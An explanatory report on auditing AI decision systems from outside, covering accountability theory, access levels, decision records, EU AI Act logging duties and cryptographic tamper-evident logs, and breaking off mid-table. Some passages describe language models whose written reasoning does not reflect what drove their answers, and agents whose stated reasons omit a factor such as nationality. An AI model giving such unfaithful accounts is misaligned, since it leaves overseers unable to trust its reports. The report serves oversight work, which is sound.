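# Holding AI Systems to Account Without Seeing Inside the Model

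## What does it mean to hold an AI system to account without seeing inside it?

Government departments and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who receives a benefit, a loan, a job interview or a visit from an inspector. Each system contains a model, a program that has learned from past data to turn an input, such as a claim form, into an output, such as a score. Legislatures, auditors, regulators and courts have to keep these systems within the law, but they seldom get to examine the model. Some models are too complicated for anyone to interpret. Companies may also keep their models as trade secrets, and governments may classify theirs. Overseers therefore hold these systems to account through records, tests, inspections, reporting duties and contract terms.

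A hypothetical benefits agency receives 200,000 claims a year. A company (the developer) trained a model on the agency's past fraud cases, and the agency (the operator) runs every new claim through it. The model scores each claim from 0 to 100 for the likelihood of fraud. Claims that score above 80, about 10,000 a year, go to investigators, who ask the claimant for documents and check them. In about 3,000 of those cases, the investigators stop payment. The other 7,000 claimants wait longer and then get their money. Nobody at the agency can explain why one claim scored 83 and another 78.

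### Accountability as a relation

Writers on AI oversight often start from a definition by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the example, the agency is the actor and a parliamentary committee is one of its forums. The company is also an actor, though under its contract it may owe explanations only to the agency and not directly to the committee. The model is not an actor, because a program cannot owe anyone an explanation or suffer a penalty. Holding an AI system to account therefore always means holding the people and organisations behind it to account.

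Scholars have argued over whether the definition of accountability should include consequences or whether reporting and debate are enough. Bovens included consequences because, in his view, the possibility of a sanction, even one the forum never uses, distinguishes being held to account from merely supplying information. He preferred the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen often have no formal power to punish but still win redress for people, and because forums often judge an actor favourably and may even reward it.

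Transparency is only part of accountability. If the agency published its scoring rules on a website, it would be transparent, but no particular body would have to read them, and the agency would not have to answer anyone who did. Bovens treated openness as a prerequisite for accountability because it can give a forum the information it needs. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) makes the same point about algorithms, arguing that transparency and explainability are necessary but not sufficient for accountability. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also point out that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, so publication would not help most readers understand the most advanced systems.

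### The overseers and their powers

An overseer is any body that checks an AI system from outside the organisation running it. Overseers differ widely in what they can demand and how they can act on the response.

A legislature can question ministers and officials, and can back its questions with the power to change the law, refuse money or force a resignation. State auditors, such as the Government Accountability Office in the United States, examine how public bodies spend and perform, and report to the legislature. As Bovens observed, audit offices and ombudsmen can expose waste and recommend changes but usually cannot enforce them; parliament has to press the minister, who presses the head of the agency. An inspector general does similar work from an office attached to a single department. Regulators enforce particular statutes and can often impose penalties themselves. For example, according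 to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), authorities enforcing the European Union's data protection law can fine an organisation up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for severe violations. A court acts only when someone brings a case, but it can then order the parties to produce evidence and strike down an unlawful decision.

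Outside auditors have the least power, though they sometimes have the most expertise. An audit is a structured check of a system against stated criteria by someone who did not build it. Cen and Alur distinguish auditors the organisation hires, under a contract that sets the scope of the work, from those it does not hire, such as journalists, non-profit groups and a regulator's own staff.

Public bodies answer to several overseers at once, which Bovens called "the problem of many eyes", and a file that satisfies one overseer can be useless to another. A court wants to know whether the benefits agency acted lawfully towards one claimant. The state auditor asks whether the model saves more than it costs, and the committee may care most about whether the policy is fair.

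### Why the inside is hard to read

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of numbers and arithmetic. The weights are the numbers set during training, and the largest models have trillions of them. The activations are the intermediate results that the model calculates from its weights for each input. The weights and activations are together called the model internals.

An automatic procedure, not an engineer, sets a model's weights, adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs fit the training examples. A developer can therefore print every weight and still not know what rule the weights together implement. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". They use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand of their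 workings, and they warn that it may widen as models grow.

Researchers disagree about how far the gap will close. Anthropic long ran a team whose main aim was to explain neural networks completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team had already given up ambitious reverse-engineering for narrower practical problems. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire is more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he estimates from preliminary audits of one language model that roughly 90 per cent of the units examined have one main job, and that only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He offers this as a working hypothesis. Even if it holds, a list of what each unit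 responds to would not by itself tell the claimant why her payment stopped, because many units together produce a score.

A fraud-scoring model may be much smaller than a language model, and a statistician with access might understand it well enough. If the obstacle is secrecy, a court can order the company to give access, but that won't make the model understandable if experts can't interpret it. Sometimes both obstacles are present, as in what the legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls the "double black box", where inscrutable AI is used in secret government decision-making.

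### Kinds of access

What an overseer can establish depends heavily on the access the developer and operator give it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the kinds of access in the table below; the examples come from the invented agency.

| Access | What the overseer gets | What it could see at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
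| Black-box | Permission to send inputs and see outputs, and nothing more | The scores of two made-up claims that differ only in the claimant's age |
| Grey-box | Some limited information from inside the model | The exact probability behind a score, before the system rounds it |
| White-box | The weights and activations, and the ability to train the model further | Which intermediate calculations push the score up when the address changes |
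| Outside-the-box | Documents, training data, code, test results, deployment records, staff | The past fraud cases in the training data, and whether most came from one district |

Black-, grey- and white-box access differ in how much of the model an auditor can see, from least to most. Outside-the-box access is separate from this scale because it covers material other than the model, such as meeting minutes. Even with all the model's weights, an auditor could not learn from them who chose the threshold of 80, or why, but might learn this quickly from the minutes of the meeting where it was discussed.

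"Grey-box" has a second meaning that causes confusion. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigations after an incident, uses it for access to logs, prompts and other deployment records without the model's internals. Casper and colleagues would count this as outside-the-box access. The forensics paper's typical grey-box investigator is an organisation that runs somebody else's model, like the benefits agency, which cannot give the committee the internals because the company never gave them to the agency.

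Nobody has a complete view of an AI system. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that a developer's own staff have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often see behaviour that controlled tests miss. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments of AI still rely on public information and publicly available products. Auditors disagree about whether black-box access is enough for a serious audit.

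### Constraining what no one can observe

Institutions faced this difficulty long before computers. No judge or member of parliament can observe the reasoning of an official who refuses a permit. The official may have applied the rule, misread it, or disliked the applicant. Administrative law requires the official to keep a file and give reasons, and it lets the applicant appeal. Reviewers also compare the decision with those in similar cases. If the reasons are inadequate, the decision is overturned, and the official's career may suffer.

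Records are the oldest part of accountability. Bovens traces the word to 1085, when William I required the property holders of England to render a count of what they possessed. Today authorities account to citizens instead, but they still rely on records to do so. *Accountability Capture* (2025) argues that any form of record-keeping can support accountability, as long as the records help an actor give its account to a forum.

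Bovens used "the problem of many hands" to describe organisations in which so many people shape a policy that an outsider cannot work out who caused what. One solution is for overseers to treat the organisation as a single actor and hold it answerable for the collective result. The same approach suits the benefits agency, where a company trained the model, a manager set the threshold and an investigator stopped the payment. A court that holds the agency liable for wrongful refusals need not decide how much the model was to blame.

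Accountability has much of its effect before anyone passes judgement. Bovens noted that officials who expect hard questions adjust their conduct in advance. An agency that will have to defend its threshold next spring has a reason to choose it carefully now, though that reason is only as strong as the agency's expectation that someone will ask.

The comparison between a model and an official is limited because an official can answer follow-up questions under oath. A scoring model gives no reasons unless someone builds a tool to produce them. A language model can write out its reasoning, but this may leave out what drove the result, and Lindsey reports growing concern at Anthropic that newer models do more of their work without putting it into words. A model is easier to examine in one respect, because an auditor with black-box access can submit the same claim a thousand times with one fact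 changed, which would be impractical with an official.

### Conduct, governance and outcomes

According to Bovens, an actor may have to report on its task performance, procedures and outcomes. An overseer of an AI system can check these instead of the system's internals.

Conduct is what the system did. Evidence of conduct includes logs (automatic, time-stamped records of events), records of individual decisions and test results. At the agency, conduct covers which claims the model scored, what score each received and which version of the model produced it.

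Governance is how people ran the system: who approved it, what they tested beforehand, who set the threshold, what training the investigators had and who could switch the model off. The evidence for this is mostly in documents and in what staff remember.

Outcomes are the effects on claimants and public money. Suppose foreign nationals file 20,000 of the agency's 200,000 claims and the model flags 2,000 of them, or 10 per cent. It flags 8,000 of the 180,000 claims from citizens, or 4.4 per cent, so a foreign national is 2.25 times as likely to face an investigation. Suppose investigators then stop payment in 30 per cent of flagged cases in both groups. A defender of the model can say that its flags prove correct equally often for both groups. A critic can reply that 7 per cent of all foreign claimants wait for money the agency owed them, against about 3 per cent of citizens. Both are correct,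 and choosing between them is a political judgement that inspecting the weights would not settle. The figures also depend on the investigators' decisions, because a payment stopped by mistake counts as a correct flag until somebody appeals.

Good results under one heading do not guarantee good results under another. For example, an agency can have flawless paperwork and still run a model that flags the wrong people, or it may have a model with decent statistics but no one in charge of it.

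### What a parliamentary committee would want to know

A committee looking into the benefits agency might begin with questions like these:

- How many claims did the model score last year, and how many did it flag?
- Which facts about a claimant does it use, and can a change in one of them, such as a postcode, carry a claim over the threshold?
- Who set the threshold at 80, on what evidence, and who may move it?
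- What does the contract let the agency and its auditors inspect?
- Do investigators see the score, and how often do they clear a claim that the model flagged?
- How often do investigators find fraud in flagged claims, compared with claims picked at random?
- How do the rates of flagging and stopping differ by age, sex, disability and nationality?
- How long did cleared claimants wait, and how many of those who lost their payments won on appeal?
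- What has the system cost, and what has it saved?

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a real counterpart. Its model scores requests for advances, which are early payments to people newly claiming the benefit Universal Credit, and refers the riskiest to an employee who approves or declines them. The DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), answers several of the committee's questions. The employee does not see a risk rating or know that the model made the referral, and the department mixes in randomly chosen requests as a comparison. The model finds fraud risk about three times as effectively as random selection, and requests that staff clear after a referral take a median of one day longer to pay. The department withheld the model's version, architecture and training data, and how often staff use it, citing an exemption in freedom of information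 law. The record is therefore fairly informative about governance and outcomes but contains almost nothing about conduct. The National Audit Office, the UK's state auditor, gives an estimate of £4.4 million in savings since May 2022 in *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*.

In its *Universal Credit Advances Model – Fairness Assessment* (2025), the department reported a pattern much like the invented one. The model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals, but staff rejected referred requests from both groups at equivalent rates. Claimants in some age groups were more likely to be referred, and their referrals were less likely to be correct. The department committed to retraining the model and judged it reasonable to keep using it in the meantime. Age was the only legally protected characteristic it could test, because too few of the flagged claimants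 had answered the optional equality questions.

In October 2026 a Conservative MP, Ben Spencer, asked the department how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion it had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The reply, published by the UK Parliament as *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures and said the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That is consistent with the transparency record only if checking a suspicious request before payment does not count as a fraud investigation. A committee would do better to ask about every model that changes how staff treat a claim, whatever the department calls the next step.

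## What must a record contain for an outsider to reconstruct a decision?

The benefits agency stops a claimant's payments after the model scores her claim at 83. Eight months later, a state auditor picks her case for review. By then the company has replaced the model and the investigator has changed jobs, so the auditor has to work out what happened mostly from what the agency recorded at the time.

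### Logs, decision records and governance records

Software automatically writes a log of time-stamped events. One line might show that version 3.2 of the model gave claim 118204 a score of 83 at 09:12:07 on 3 March 2026. The log is good evidence of what the system did, but it contains nothing about the investigator who read the claimant's bank statements three weeks later.

A decision record covers one case from beginning to end and connects what the software did to what people did. Courts and ombudsmen rely on these records most, because the complaints they receive usually concern one person.

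Governance records are about the system, not any claimant. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes three types. An approval permits an action, such as putting a model into service. A waiver lets staff depart from a normal safeguard for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a statement that someone vouches for, for example about the licensing of the training data. Organisations often leave such decisions in email threads. Engineers' tools keep a detailed technical history but often omit who approved a change and why.

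### One complete record

The table gives the whole decision record for the invented claim. For each field, it also lists a question that would go unanswered if the agency had left that field out.

| Field | Entry for claim 118204 | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Scored 3 March 2026, 09:12:07 | Did the agency change the model before or after this score? |
| Model and configuration | Fraud model 3.2, settings file 17 | Which version should an auditor rerun, and who else did it score? |
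| Input | Claim form of 1 March, stored copy 118204-A | Did the claimant or a clerk supply a wrong fact? |
| Data retrieved | Payroll register, searched by name and town: wages of €640 a month from a bakery | Where did the suspicion of undeclared wages come from? |
| Output | Score of 83 | Did the model single out this claim, or did a person? |
| Threshold | Refer above 80, in force since 12 January 2026, approval G-31 | Did the rule of the day call for an investigation? |
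| Human action | Investigator 41 opened the case on 5 March, requested bank statements and stopped payment on 24 March | Who answers for stopping the payment? |
| Reasons | Payroll register shows undeclared wages; bank statements show none, but claimant may have a second account | Was the ground lawful, and what should the claimant contest? |
| Appeal or correction | Appeal on 9 April; on 12 June a reviewer found that the wages belonged to another woman of the same name and restored payment with arrears | Was the flag correct, and did anyone repair the cause? |

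These entries let the auditor find the fault quickly. The agency searched the payroll register by name and town, found the wrong woman, and entered her wages into a model that then worked as its developer intended. A perfect explanation of the model's weights would not have helped the auditor find this fault, because it would have shown only that undeclared wages raise the score.

Several fields are easy to record badly. The input must be the claim as it stood on 3 March. If the record only links to the claimant's current file, an auditor who opens it in November will see the corrected information instead of the information the model flagged. The record also needs a copy of the payroll entry, because another office controls that entry and may change it at any time. The "model version" field must cover everything around the model that affects the result. For a language model, this includes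 its standing instructions, the settings that control how varied its answers are, and the documents it can look up.

Rerunning the decision is a good test of whether the record is complete. If the agency has kept version 3.2, the auditor can run that version on the stored input and payroll entry and should get 83 again. A different score suggests that the record is missing something that affected the result. The auditor can then remove the bakery wages and run the claim again. If the score drops to 35, the mistaken wages put the claim over the threshold.

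The agency also needs a shorter record for each of the 190,000 claims that the model did not flag. Without these records, an overseer could study how the agency treated people whose claims were flagged, but could not work out whose claims get flagged or at what rate.

### A design for audit trails

Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented bank whose chatbot answers questions about mortgages. A customer follows its advice and later learns from the bank's underwriters that the product was unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version was running that day, what instructions it had, and who had approved it for that group of customers. In many organisations, these facts are scattered across engineering tools, configuration files and email threads.

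Their proposed audit trail puts technical events and human decisions into one chronological record. It has three layers:

- **Capture.** Small pieces of code attached to the existing software report each event, such as the end of a training run or a change of settings. Staff enter approvals, waivers and attestations through a form that asks for the responsible person, the rationale, the scope and any conditions.
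- **Store.** The system adds each event to the end of the record and never overwrites an earlier one. Each entry also carries a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the data, which helps to expose later tampering.
- **Use.** An auditor filters the record by model, dataset or deployment and gets a timeline.

Every event has the same core fields: an identifier, a time, the system, the person or program that acted, the type of event, the model, dataset and deployment concerned, and further details. A regulator or an industry can add requirements. For instance, a profile for high-risk systems might require an approval before any deployment.

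At the benefits agency, the auditor could filter for the fraud model and find approval G-31, in which the head of the fraud unit lowered the threshold from 85 to 80. A score of 83 would not have led to an investigation under the old threshold. The auditor might also find a waiver, valid until 30 June, that allowed payroll searches without a date of birth because some employers had not supplied one. The decision record shows that the agency confused two women, but only with the waiver can the auditor see that a named manager had accepted that risk in advance, which is a more serious matter for a committee than a clerk's mistake.

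The design also covers cases where a company will not share its records. The company can publish a signed reference to an entry, along with a few harmless details such as the model's version number. The agency's auditor can then check that the two organisations' records are consistent without reading the company's data.

The researchers built a small open-source version to show that developers can add such a trail to common tools with little extra code. They did not test it in a working bank or hospital, and they leave the question of whether audit trails change anyone's behaviour to future field experiments. They also acknowledge that a trail shows the order of events but not their causes, so the bank in their example would still have to interview staff to learn why the customer received bad advice.

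### Agents that take many steps

An AI agent carries out a task in a series of steps, using tools such as search, email or a payment system. Suppose the agency uses an agent for the first stage of each investigation. The agent reads the claim, searches the payroll register, writes to the employer, has a second agent check the address, and drafts a decision. A record with only one input and one output would leave out most of what an outsider needs to reconstruct the decision.

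The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) use "auditability" to mean that people with the right authority can reconstruct and check what an agent decided and did, during its work and afterwards. They ask developers to log the inputs, every use of a tool and its parameters, the outputs and the outcomes. They also ask for a record of the agent's written reasoning, including plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its choices.

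The parameters matter more for an agent than they did for the scoring model. An engineer had fixed the scoring model's payroll search in advance, so the auditor could read the method in a settings file. An agent may choose its own search terms, using a date of birth for one claimant and only a surname for the next. Outcomes also need their own entries, because an agent's actions can have effects before it reaches a final decision. If it writes to the employer on Monday and clears the claimant on Tuesday, the final decision does not mention the letter, which may have led the employer to fire her.

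Bengio and colleagues expect the developer to build the logging, and the operator to adapt it to the setting, protect the logs and set up alerts. They also expect whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents to keep the record coherent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) similarly calls for one entry at each handoff between agents. If the company runs the coordinating software, the agency may hold only fragments of the record of its own decision.

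A complete trail may still be unreadable. The companion report therefore treats legibility, meaning whether people can understand what the agent did, as a separate principle. It describes a proposed "Minimal Explanation Packet" that contains a summary of the plan, each tool's inputs and outputs, and indicators of whether the agent complied with policy.

### What European law requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, which include systems for the uses listed in Annex III and certain AI in products covered by Annex I. The Act's "provider" is roughly the developer, and its "deployer" is the operator. Suppose the agency is in the EU and its model falls under Annex III.

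*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, or to the deployer's monitoring in use. The Article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The Article has no such list for a fraud-scoring model, so the provider has considerable room to decide whether to log the threshold or the payroll entry.

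Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26 gives deployers the same duty. It also requires them to arrange competent human oversight and to inform people subject to AI-assisted decisions (summarised in the European Commission's *Article 26*). Six months is short for a benefits case. The agency scored claim 118204 on 3 March, so a log kept for only the minimum period would be deleted in early September, two months before the auditor arrived. An auditor could argue that the "appropriate" period must outlast appeals and audits, but the Act sets no figure beyond the six-month minimum.

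None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force six days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already in service by the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The agency could therefore run its current model for more than three years before the logging duties applied to it.

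The legislators gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, sets common requirements and an information model for recording events. National standards bodies voted on a draft between November 2025 and February 2026. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had reached the final draft stage, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed it there in September. A European companion, prEN 18229-1, went out for comment in May 2026 as part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). According to VDE, a German standards and engineering association, the European draft covers how to use risk management to choose which events to log, and which events deployers need for monitoring. The European standard may eventually settle some of what Article 12 leaves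 open.

Bengio and colleagues see regulators and standards bodies converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct a decision. Article 12 explicitly requires only that logging be automatic.

### Stated reasons and real causes

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and an agency could copy that text into the "reasons" field, but the text is weak evidence of what produced the answer. Bengio and colleagues cite research by Anthropic suggesting that written reasoning is not always faithful to the model's underlying reasoning, and report that work at Google DeepMind reinforces the finding. They still recommend logging the written reasoning, which is sensible if auditors treat it as a lead. A log of tool use is firmer evidence, provided the surrounding software writes it rather than the model. If the model's written reasoning mentions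 a check of the address register and the log contains no such search, the auditor should believe the log.

An auditor can also test the stated reasons directly. Suppose the agent recommends stopping a payment and cites an inconsistent address history. The auditor submits the same claim 100 times as a citizen's and 100 times as a foreign national's. If the agent recommends stopping payment 20 times in the first set and 70 times in the second, and never mentions nationality, its stated reasons omit something that affects the result. Finding no such difference would not prove that the stated reasons are the real ones, because the auditor may not have thought to vary the fact that mattered.

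An official's written reasons, like a model's explanation, may not match the real reasons for a decision. Under administrative law, the decision is therefore judged on the ground the agency gave, and is invalid if that ground fails. The agency should therefore keep the model's text separate from the reasons field, where a named official states the ground the agency is prepared to defend.

### Signatures without scrutiny

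Investigator 41's name in the record proves that someone acted, but not that she thought about it. Perplexity and Anthropic, two AI companies whose evidence to the US government Bengio and colleagues summarise, both describe "approval fatigue", in which people who see one confirmation request after another begin to approve them without looking. However, the companion report also cites Anthropic's measurements of agents in use, in which experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupted the agent more often.

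*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, warns companies that an organisation chart does not prove human oversight. They need to show who reviewed the output, what that person had authority to decide, what triggered an intervention, where the case went next, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

An outsider can detect a review that was only a formality if the records include what the reviewer did before signing. At the agency, investigators clear 70 per cent of flagged claims, so as a group they do not simply follow the model. One investigator might still stop payment in 95 per cent of her cases, after a median of 90 seconds and without opening the bank statements. That pattern would justify a closer look, though she may receive the most clear-cut cases. It is also more informative when a reviewer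 agrees with the model without being able to see its score, as at Britain's DWP.

### Too many records, and too much in them

An auditor who spent five minutes on each record would need about 830 hours, or half a working year, to read the records of the agency's 10,000 flagged claims, and ten years to read all 200,000. If an agent took 40 steps in each investigation, the flagged claims alone would generate 400,000 entries a year.

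Random sampling is useful for measuring common faults but poor at finding rare ones. A random sample of 400 flagged claims gives the share with a defect to within about five percentage points. But if the payroll search confused ten of the 10,000 claimants, a sample of 400 has only about a one in three chance of including any of them. A search of the whole record would find every case in which the agency matched wages without a date of birth, but only if the record stores the matching method in its own field rather than in free text. Ojewale and colleagues argue that large audit trails need software that can summarise them and pick out anomalies.

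Fuller records also expose more people. The file on claim 118204 contains the claimant's bank statements and the wages of a stranger who shares her name. In its guidance on agents, described by Bengio and colleagues, Google warns that attackers may target the logs. Timings of each investigator's work can reveal careless decisions, but employers can also use them to surveil staff, which Ojewale and colleagues say logging should not legitimise.

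Their remedy is to prefer metadata to raw text, and to keep hashes or redacted summaries in the main trail with pointers to fuller logs under stricter access. The fuller logs remain necessary. With only a hash of the payroll entry, the auditor could check whether a copy was genuine, but could not recover the entry if the payroll office had since deleted it. Nobody would then discover that the wages belonged to someone else. The agency would do better to keep the entry in a restricted store until the time for appeals and audits has passed, and to log everyone who opens it.

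For discrimination checks, by contrast, the agency may hold too little personal data. An overseer cannot compare ethnic groups, for example, if no record contains ethnicity. The European Union's 2026 amendment gives deployers of high-risk systems the legal basis that providers already had for using such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and under safeguards. The agency would still have to obtain the data, and the DWP's experience suggests that many claimants will not volunteer it.

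## How can an overseer know that the records are complete and unaltered?

The state auditor reads the record of claim 118204 eight months after the agency scored the claim. In that time, an employee with the right password could have changed the score, rewritten the reasons or deleted the entry. Cryptography, the mathematics behind secure messages and digital signatures, can expose changes and deletions made after a record enters the log. It cannot expose events that nobody logged, so the auditor has to look for those by comparing the log with records that other people keep.

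### Hashes, chains and trees

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, which is widely used, produces a hash of 32 bytes. The same file always has the same hash, and changing even one digit gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the auditor notes a record's hash in March, she can hash the agency's file again in November and compare the two to see whether the record has changed.

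A hash chain avoids the need to note 200,000 separate hashes a year. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so the latest hash depends on the whole log. If someone edits entry 5, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 6. The forger can update entry 6, but that changes entry 6's hash, so entry 7 must be updated too, and so on to the end. A computer can do this quickly, so the chain stops the log's owner from cheating only if an outsider already holds the hash of a later entry. Chains are also slow to check, because the auditor has to work through every entry after the one that interests her.

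A Merkle tree avoids the slow check by joining hashes in pairs. Here is one with eight records, r1 to r8:

```
                    root
              /              \
          h1234              h5678
         /     \            /     \
      h12       h34      h56       h78
      / \       / \      / \       / \
    h1   h2   h3   h4  h5   h6   h7   h8
    |    |    |    |   |    |    |    |
    r1   r2   r3   r4  r5   r6   r7   r8
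```

The hash of r1 is h1, the hash of h1 and h2 together is h12, and so on up to a single hash called the root. Suppose r5 shows that an investigator stopped payment on a claim that scored 78, below the threshold of 80. After the claimant complains, a manager changes the 78 to 81. That changes h5, and therefore h56, h5678 and the root, but not the other 11 hashes. The auditor received the root in March. When she recalculates it from the agency's present records, she gets a different result, so she knows that somebody has changed the records. If she also kept the intermediate hashes, she can find the altered record by following the mismatches down from the root through h5678 and h56 to h5.

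An inclusion proof shows that one record is in the tree without revealing the others. To prove that r5 is in the tree, the agency supplies r5 and the hashes h6, h78 and h1234. The auditor hashes r5 to get h5, joins it with h6 to get h56, joins that with h78 to get h5678, and joins that with h1234. If the result matches the root she holds, r5 was in the tree in exactly this form.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 records, a little over five years of the agency's claims, needs a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. *Right to History* (2026), a proposal for logging what AI agents do on a computer, cites a calculation by Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach that a log of 80 million events needs a proof of about 3 kilobytes.

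The log also grows, and a consistency proof lets the auditor check that today's version contains everything in yesterday's. Suppose the log held r1 to r4 on Monday night, with root h1234, and holds r1 to r8 on Tuesday night. The agency supplies h5678, and the auditor joins it to Monday's root. If the result matches Tuesday's root, Monday's records are all still there, unaltered and in the same order. If Monday's log had ended at r6, the agency would supply h1234, h56 and h78. The auditor would rebuild the old root from h1234 and h56, and the new one from all three. For a log of 1,048,576 records, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes.

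In *RFC 9162*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify these proofs for Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that exposes wrongly issued website certificates. Certificate Transparency now covers billions of certificates, according to *Right to History*.

### Lodging the root with an outsider

All of this depends on the auditor having a root that the agency cannot change. If the agency sends her the latest root every midnight, it can still alter that day's records until then, so a shorter interval gives better protection. A root is only 32 bytes, so sending one every hour would use almost no bandwidth.

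Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest log operator can show different versions of the log to different people. The agency might keep one tree for the auditor and another for the courts, each consistent with its own earlier roots. The two bodies would discover this only by comparing the roots they received. Printing each root in an official gazette would make the comparison easy and make it hard for the agency to claim later that it had sent a different root.

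### Committing to a rule without publishing it

A hash alone does not always hide the original value. If the agency published the hash of its threshold, anyone could hash the whole numbers from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. A cryptographic commitment prevents this by mixing in a long random number before hashing. The commitment is hiding, because outsiders cannot work out the value, and binding, because the agency cannot later claim to have chosen a different one. To open the commitment, the agency reveals the value and the random number, and anyone can check them against the published commitment.

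*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method of oversight based on cryptographic commitments, which it compares to sealed envelopes. The method is meant to let an agency show, without publishing its rule, that it applied one fixed rule to everyone and chose that rule before knowing whom it would affect. Publishing a rule for detecting fraud may teach people how to evade it, and the inputs are often private. Publication also leaves doubt about whether the agency used the published rule in any given case.

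In this design, the agency publishes a commitment to its rule before making any decisions, then separate commitments to the input and outcome of each case. A zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else, shows that the committed rule turns the committed input into the committed outcome. At the benefits agency, every claimant could check that her score came from the same model as everyone else's, without seeing the model or anyone else's claim. The agency could also prove that her score would have been the same if her sex were different. If a dispute reached court, a judge could order the agency to open the commitments. If the agency refused, or claimed to have lost the random number needed to open them, the court would at least know that it had not complied and could assume the worst about the contents.

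Kroll and colleagues applied the method to the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which awards 50,000 visas a year. Some applicants suspect favouritism, and in the 2012 lottery programming errors led the State Department to announce incorrect results. Publishing all the code would not have settled the suspicion, because the program took its random numbers from the operating system and nobody could repeat the draw. Under their proposal, the department would commit to its software and the list of applications in advance. It would then combine its own secret number with one drawn at a public ceremony, and prove that the winners followed from these inputs. They acknowledged that it is harder to prove the department has not added invented applicants to the list. They also stressed that engineers must build in these features from the start.

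### How a proof can reveal nothing

Disarmament inspectors face a physical version of the problem. They need to know that an object is a real nuclear warhead before its owner gets credit for dismantling it, but they must not learn its design. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a solution and tests it in computer simulations.

The inspectors send neutrons through the object onto an array of detectors. Beforehand, the owner secretly loads each detector with a count that a real warhead would bring up to an agreed total. If that total is 1,000 and a real warhead lets 300 neutrons reach a certain detector, the owner preloads 700. The inspectors then read about 1,000 at every detector, so the image is blank and contains nothing about the design. A fake that lets 450 neutrons reach that same detector produces a reading of 1,150.

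The owner could cheat by preloading an array with 550 to match the fake. The inspectors therefore test the object alongside a reference warhead and choose at random which preloaded array goes with which item. If the array made for the fake ends up behind the reference warhead, it reads 850. A cheating owner has a one in two chance of escaping detection in each test, and less than a one in a thousand chance of escaping it in all of ten tests.

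Digital proofs use the same principle. The prover commits to an answer and then faces random questions that only an honest prover can be sure of passing. In many current systems a hash function generates the questions, so the overseer need not be present. Software proofs also share a limit of the warhead test, which shows only that the object matches the reference. The inspectors need some other reason to believe the reference is genuine, such as having picked it themselves from a deployed missile.

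### Proofs about machine-learning models

A proof about a model covers every multiplication in the calculation, and for years this took too much computation for all but small models. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) traces the progress from an image classifier with 15 million weights to zkLLM, the first system to handle a language model with 13 billion. That proof took just under 15 minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM on a smaller model. The largest systems in the table appear in Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, which presents one and compares it with FlashProve, a system from Anthropic.

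| System | Weights in the model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Hides the weights? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkCNN | 15 million | 88 seconds | 341 kB | Yes | *Toward Web 4.0* |
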